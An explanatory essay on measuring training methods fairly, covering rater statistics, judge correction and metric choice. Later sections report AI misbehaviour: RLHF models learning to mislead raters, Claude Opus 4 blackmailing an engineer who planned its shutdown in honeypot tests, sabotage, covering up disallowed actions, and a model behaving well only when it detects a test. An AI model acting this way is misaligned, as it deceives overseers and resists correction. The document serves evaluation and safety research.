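The table's figures apply only if every comparison is independent and has a winner. If raters call a fifth of the pairs a tie, 975 comparisons are needed instead of 780. Several ratings of the same pair also provide less information than the same number of independent ratings. If three people rate each of 260 pairs, and ratings of the same pair have a correlation of 0.4, the 780 ratings are worth 780 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or about 430 independent ones. For the same money, rating more prompts usually gives a more precise result than adding raters to each prompt.

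### When training makes raters less accurate

Blinding and a large sample don't help if training has taught a model to make wrong answers look right. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from human ratings and then supplies the reward. This makes human approval close to the training objective, so a test based on human approval uses a shared metric even if the raters are new.

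In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One, based on Llama 2, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs. Both models' answers could be checked reliably, because three to five people without time limits had settled the answer to each question, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

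The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with one built from human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they watched how their raters checked programs and found that the raters usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

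The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students who knew Python for the programs. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. No rater saw the same question twice. Raters had 3 minutes for a question and 10 minutes for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
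|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures cover the same problems. Raters' effort did not fall after training. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Raters' comments suggest that the question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence. Many of the wrong programs were harder to read but passed every test the rater wrote.

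Wen and colleagues also trained models on the reliable answers. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause. The 3-minute time limit probably made the raters easier to mislead, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in that time.

These results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect by making the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They reran one of the three experiments with corrections and found no support for the original claims, though they acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive. According to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique,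 Wen maintains that the setup was realistic. The 2024 study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes raters less accurate, but it illustrates how a blinded human test can go wrong when the reward imitates the raters' habits.

Later studies found related effects with other measures. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, it also increased vague wording by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs, whether or not they did so honestly, and found a substantial rise in misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Using guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took honesty into account improved both behaviour and persuasiveness.

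If a method was trained on approval, researchers should ask raters for something more specific than approval. They can give raters the source document, enough time to read it and a reference answer, and ask them to mark false statements. If the outputs are programs, researchers can run them on a large set of hidden tests. These checks cost more per output, so researchers may be able to check only a few hundred.

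### Using a few human labels to correct a judge

Researchers can combine a few hundred careful labels with thousands of cheap judge scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions, which here is the judge. In its simplest form,

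corrected score = judge's average score on unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge's score) on labelled outputs

The second term estimates the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings, so adding it removes the judge's average error. The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs under comparison. If researchers label only difficult answers and the judge is unusually lenient on those, the correction will be too large.

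The judge's scores have to be corrected separately for each method. In an invented example, a judge gives method A an average score of 0.70 and method B 0.58, and human labels average 0.15 lower than the judge's scores for A and 0.02 lower for B.

| | Method A | Method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Human label minus judge's score | −0.15 | −0.02 | |
| Corrected separately | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
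| Corrected with the pooled average, −0.085 | 0.615 | 0.495 | 0.12 |

A pooled correction subtracts the same amount from both methods' scores, so it can't change the gap between them. It leaves in place E(A) − E(B), the part of the measured gap that favours the method trained on the judge. Researchers make the same mistake when they validate a judge once, on a mixture of outputs or on a public benchmark, and apply the result to every method.

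Separate corrections need enough labels for each method. Suppose the difference between a human label and the judge's score has a standard deviation of 0.3, each method has 200 labels, and the judge has scored so many outputs that its averages are almost exact. The corrected gap has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. The two corrections differ by 0.13, so the researcher could conclude that the judge scores A's outputs higher, relative to human labels, than the other method's. But a gap of 0.01 is too small to show which method is better. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 6,900 labels per method.

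A more general formula gives the judge's scores a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it as

corrected score = λ × (average of g on the U unlabelled outputs) + average of (Z − λg) on the L labelled outputs

Here g is the judge's score and Z is the human label. The formula's expected value is E[Z] for any fixed λ, because the two λE[g] terms cancel. With λ = 0, the formula uses only the human labels.

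The best λ depends on how well the judge predicts individual labels. If the unlabelled outputs are far more numerous than the labelled ones, the best choice leaves a variance of

(1 − r²) × Var(Z) / L

where r is the correlation between judge and human scores among one method's outputs. With r = 0.7, the variance falls to 51% of its original value, so 100 labels are as useful as 196 without the judge. With r = 0.3, they are worth only 110. A judge that puts whole models in the right order but can't tell a model's good answers from its bad ones therefore saves little labelling. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning the sample size.

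Mistakes by the human raters can distort the corrected score. If method A has learned to mislead them, for example, they will overrate its outputs and its corrected score will be too high. The labels also become outdated as training continues, because the judge's error can grow when a policy learns to exploit the judge, as in the experiments on rubrics. Researchers who compare models at several stages of training therefore need new labels at each stage.

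### Choosing an unrelated metric by its errors

Picking an automatic metric because its scores have a low correlation with the training metric's can lead researchers to the wrong one. The correlation may be low simply because the metric is noisy, and two good metrics will have correlated scores because both follow quality. Researchers often pick metrics this way when human ratings are too expensive.

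In the earlier example with 16 candidates, true quality Q and the training metric's error E both have a standard deviation of 1. Selection raises Q by 1.25, and a rival method raises it by 1.50. Suppose two other metrics are available for the test.

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of its error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Correlation of its error with E | 0 | 0.4 |
| Correlation of its scores with the training metric's scores | 0.63 | 0.57 |
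| Measured gain from selection | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Measured gain from the rival | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Metric 2 shares some of the training metric's error and ranks the worse method first, although its lower correlation with the training metric makes it look less related. Metric 1 is accurate, has errors unrelated to the training metric's, and ranks the methods correctly.

To estimate how strongly two metrics' errors correlate, researchers need outputs with trusted human scores. They put both metrics on the same scale as the human scores, subtract the human score from each metric's score for every output, and correlate the two sets of differences.

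Human scores also contain errors, so subtracting the same scores from both metrics makes the metrics' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose two metrics have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, and the human scores have errors with a variance of 0.5. The estimated correlation would be 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, instead of zero. Researchers can avoid this by having two separate groups of people score the outputs and subtracting a different group's scores from each metric. As long as the groups' errors are unrelated, they don't add to the covariance.

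The sample should include outputs from every method in the comparison, because errors that are unrelated on ordinary text may increase together after training. A metric trained on other data can still share a flaw, such as failing to penalise false statements in fluent prose, that only an optimised policy exploits. The metric must also be accurate enough to distinguish the methods. Random scores share no errors with other metrics but can't rank two models, and an insensitive test may miss a real gain.

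### Reading a cross-scored table

A cross-scored table shows how each method performs on the metrics used to train the others. It has one row for each training objective and one column for each metric, and it marks the cells where the two match. The invented figures below are gains over the same untrained model, in standard deviations of each metric.

| Training objective | Metric X | Metric Y | Metric Z |
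|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 (shared) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 (shared) | 0.2 |

The columns for X and Y disagree about which method is better. The model trained on X leads by 0.6 on metric X and trails by 0.2 on metric Y. Let q be the true difference in quality between the models, and let s and t be the inflation from training on X and on Y. If each kind of inflation affects only its own metric, then

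q + s = 0.6 and q − t = −0.2

If the inflation is equal, q is 0.2 and both s and t are 0.4. If only the training on X caused inflation, q is −0.2 and the model trained on Y is better. If only the training on Y did, q is 0.6. The scores on the two shared metrics don't show how much inflation each kind of training caused, so they can't determine which model is better.

The scores on metric Z determine which trained model is better, provided that Z's errors are unrelated to both training objectives. The model trained on X scores 0.2 higher on Z. Training on either X or Y also improved the score on the other, which is evidence that both models are better than the untrained one, unless X and Y share errors.

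A simple average of the three columns would include the shared cells. Adding more metrics related to X would increase the lead of the model trained on X without providing new evidence. Cells where the metric is only partly related to the training objective, such as when both use judges from the same family, should be marked separately.

### Fixing the main measure before training

Researchers who report many metrics can usually find one that favours their method. If two methods are equally good and a researcher tests them on 5 metrics with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one metric shows a significant lead for the researcher's method is about 12%. With 20 metrics, it is about 40%. Naming the main metric in advance prevents researchers from choosing it based on the results, and they can still report the other metrics in the table.

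A metric can also influence a method's development without serving as a reward. If a team trains 16 equally good versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on a held-out metric, that score will overstate the model's quality by about 1.8 standard deviations of the measurement error, on average. A competing method that was trained only once gets no such advantage, so the final comparison needs a separate measure.

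*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training rewards that wrongly accept some answers, shows one way to enforce such a plan. Its author registered the analysis in advance, and language models wrote and ran most of the code. The software could not calculate a key result until the author had signed the specification, so neither the author nor the models could adjust the plan to fit that result.

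The forecasters' advice to announce the scoring rule makes sense when the metric is itself the goal. When the metric is only a proxy, announcing it gives developers a reason to train models to exploit its errors. An organiser can instead give the exact metric to a third party before training and tell developers only which quality will be judged.

### Audits with unfamiliar scenarios

For a quality such as honesty, researchers can test whether good behaviour extends beyond the situations used in training. In an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, some earlier models behaved badly in honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model an opportunity to do something harmful. In one, a model learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

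*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting bad behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. The main measure was the average rate of bad behaviour across three kinds of honeypot, which tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. One method trained the model on tens of millions of tokens of similar scenarios in which it behaved well. Another trained it on conversations in which it gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma.

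| Training data | Tokens | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% (shared) |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the responses | 29 million | 3% (shared) |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% (shared) |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the honeypots alone, but the two methods differed on a broader audit that the researchers also ran, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. Training on the honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misaligned behaviour in that audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, with about a twenty-eighth as much training data.

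The same pattern appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the honeypot-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

In the last step of writing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

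Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, none of which depicted the honeypots. They started from a model without assistant training and then gave it ordinary chat data. The documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. These rates are not comparable with the figures in the table because the starting model was different. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

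The audit is not fully independent, because Anthropic designed both the training and the audit, and Claude models wrote and revised much of the training data. It is unclear which model scored the audit. A Claude judge might have favoured responses that Claude had rewritten, as related judges did in the preference leakage experiments. That bias would not fully explain the result, because Claude also wrote the honeypot-like data, which did not improve audit results. But Claude rewrote the advice data more, so a judge from another company would make the comparison more convincing.

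### How far alignment training carries over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reached different results about generalisation. It tested the effect of having a model read documents about aligned or misaligned AI before its final stages of training. Documents about misaligned AI made behaviour worse in settings similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned documents. OpenAI calls these results early and thinks other kinds of documents may work better. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

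Anthropic is also still studying how its models generalise. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape alignment. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems behaved badly, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

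Training against a benchmark can still bring wider improvements. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and sycophancy. For each fault, an agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it and measured the result on several public benchmarks. A method was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so a rise from 40 to 88 out of 100 would count as 80%.

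The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not seen and on Petri, an open-source audit that puts models through long, adversarial conversations. They carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. So a method chosen for its score on a shared metric can produce real gains. The results may differ from those of the honeypot study because each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once without harming the model's general abilities, which makes a narrow fix less likely to succeed.

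The shared benchmarks do affect another comparison in the same study, between agents and experienced human researchers. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while the researchers' methods closed 20%. In one run, an agent made more than 150 attempts and could learn from the scores. The people had up to eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* therefore treats the figures less as a direct contest than as a sign that agents can find promising methods for people to refine. Scoring both sets of methods on the withheld benchmark and the audit would be fairer, although the agents would still have had more chances to improve theirs.

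Even an unfamiliar audit can fail if the model recognises it as a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at detecting tests and behaved well when it detected one. Researchers then altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. This only partly suppressed its awareness, so the true rate may be higher. Training on thousands of honeypot-like scenarios may have helped the model recognise such tests, but this experiment did not examine the cause.

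Auditors often look for this problem by checking a model's written reasoning for remarks that a situation looks artificial. This method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.
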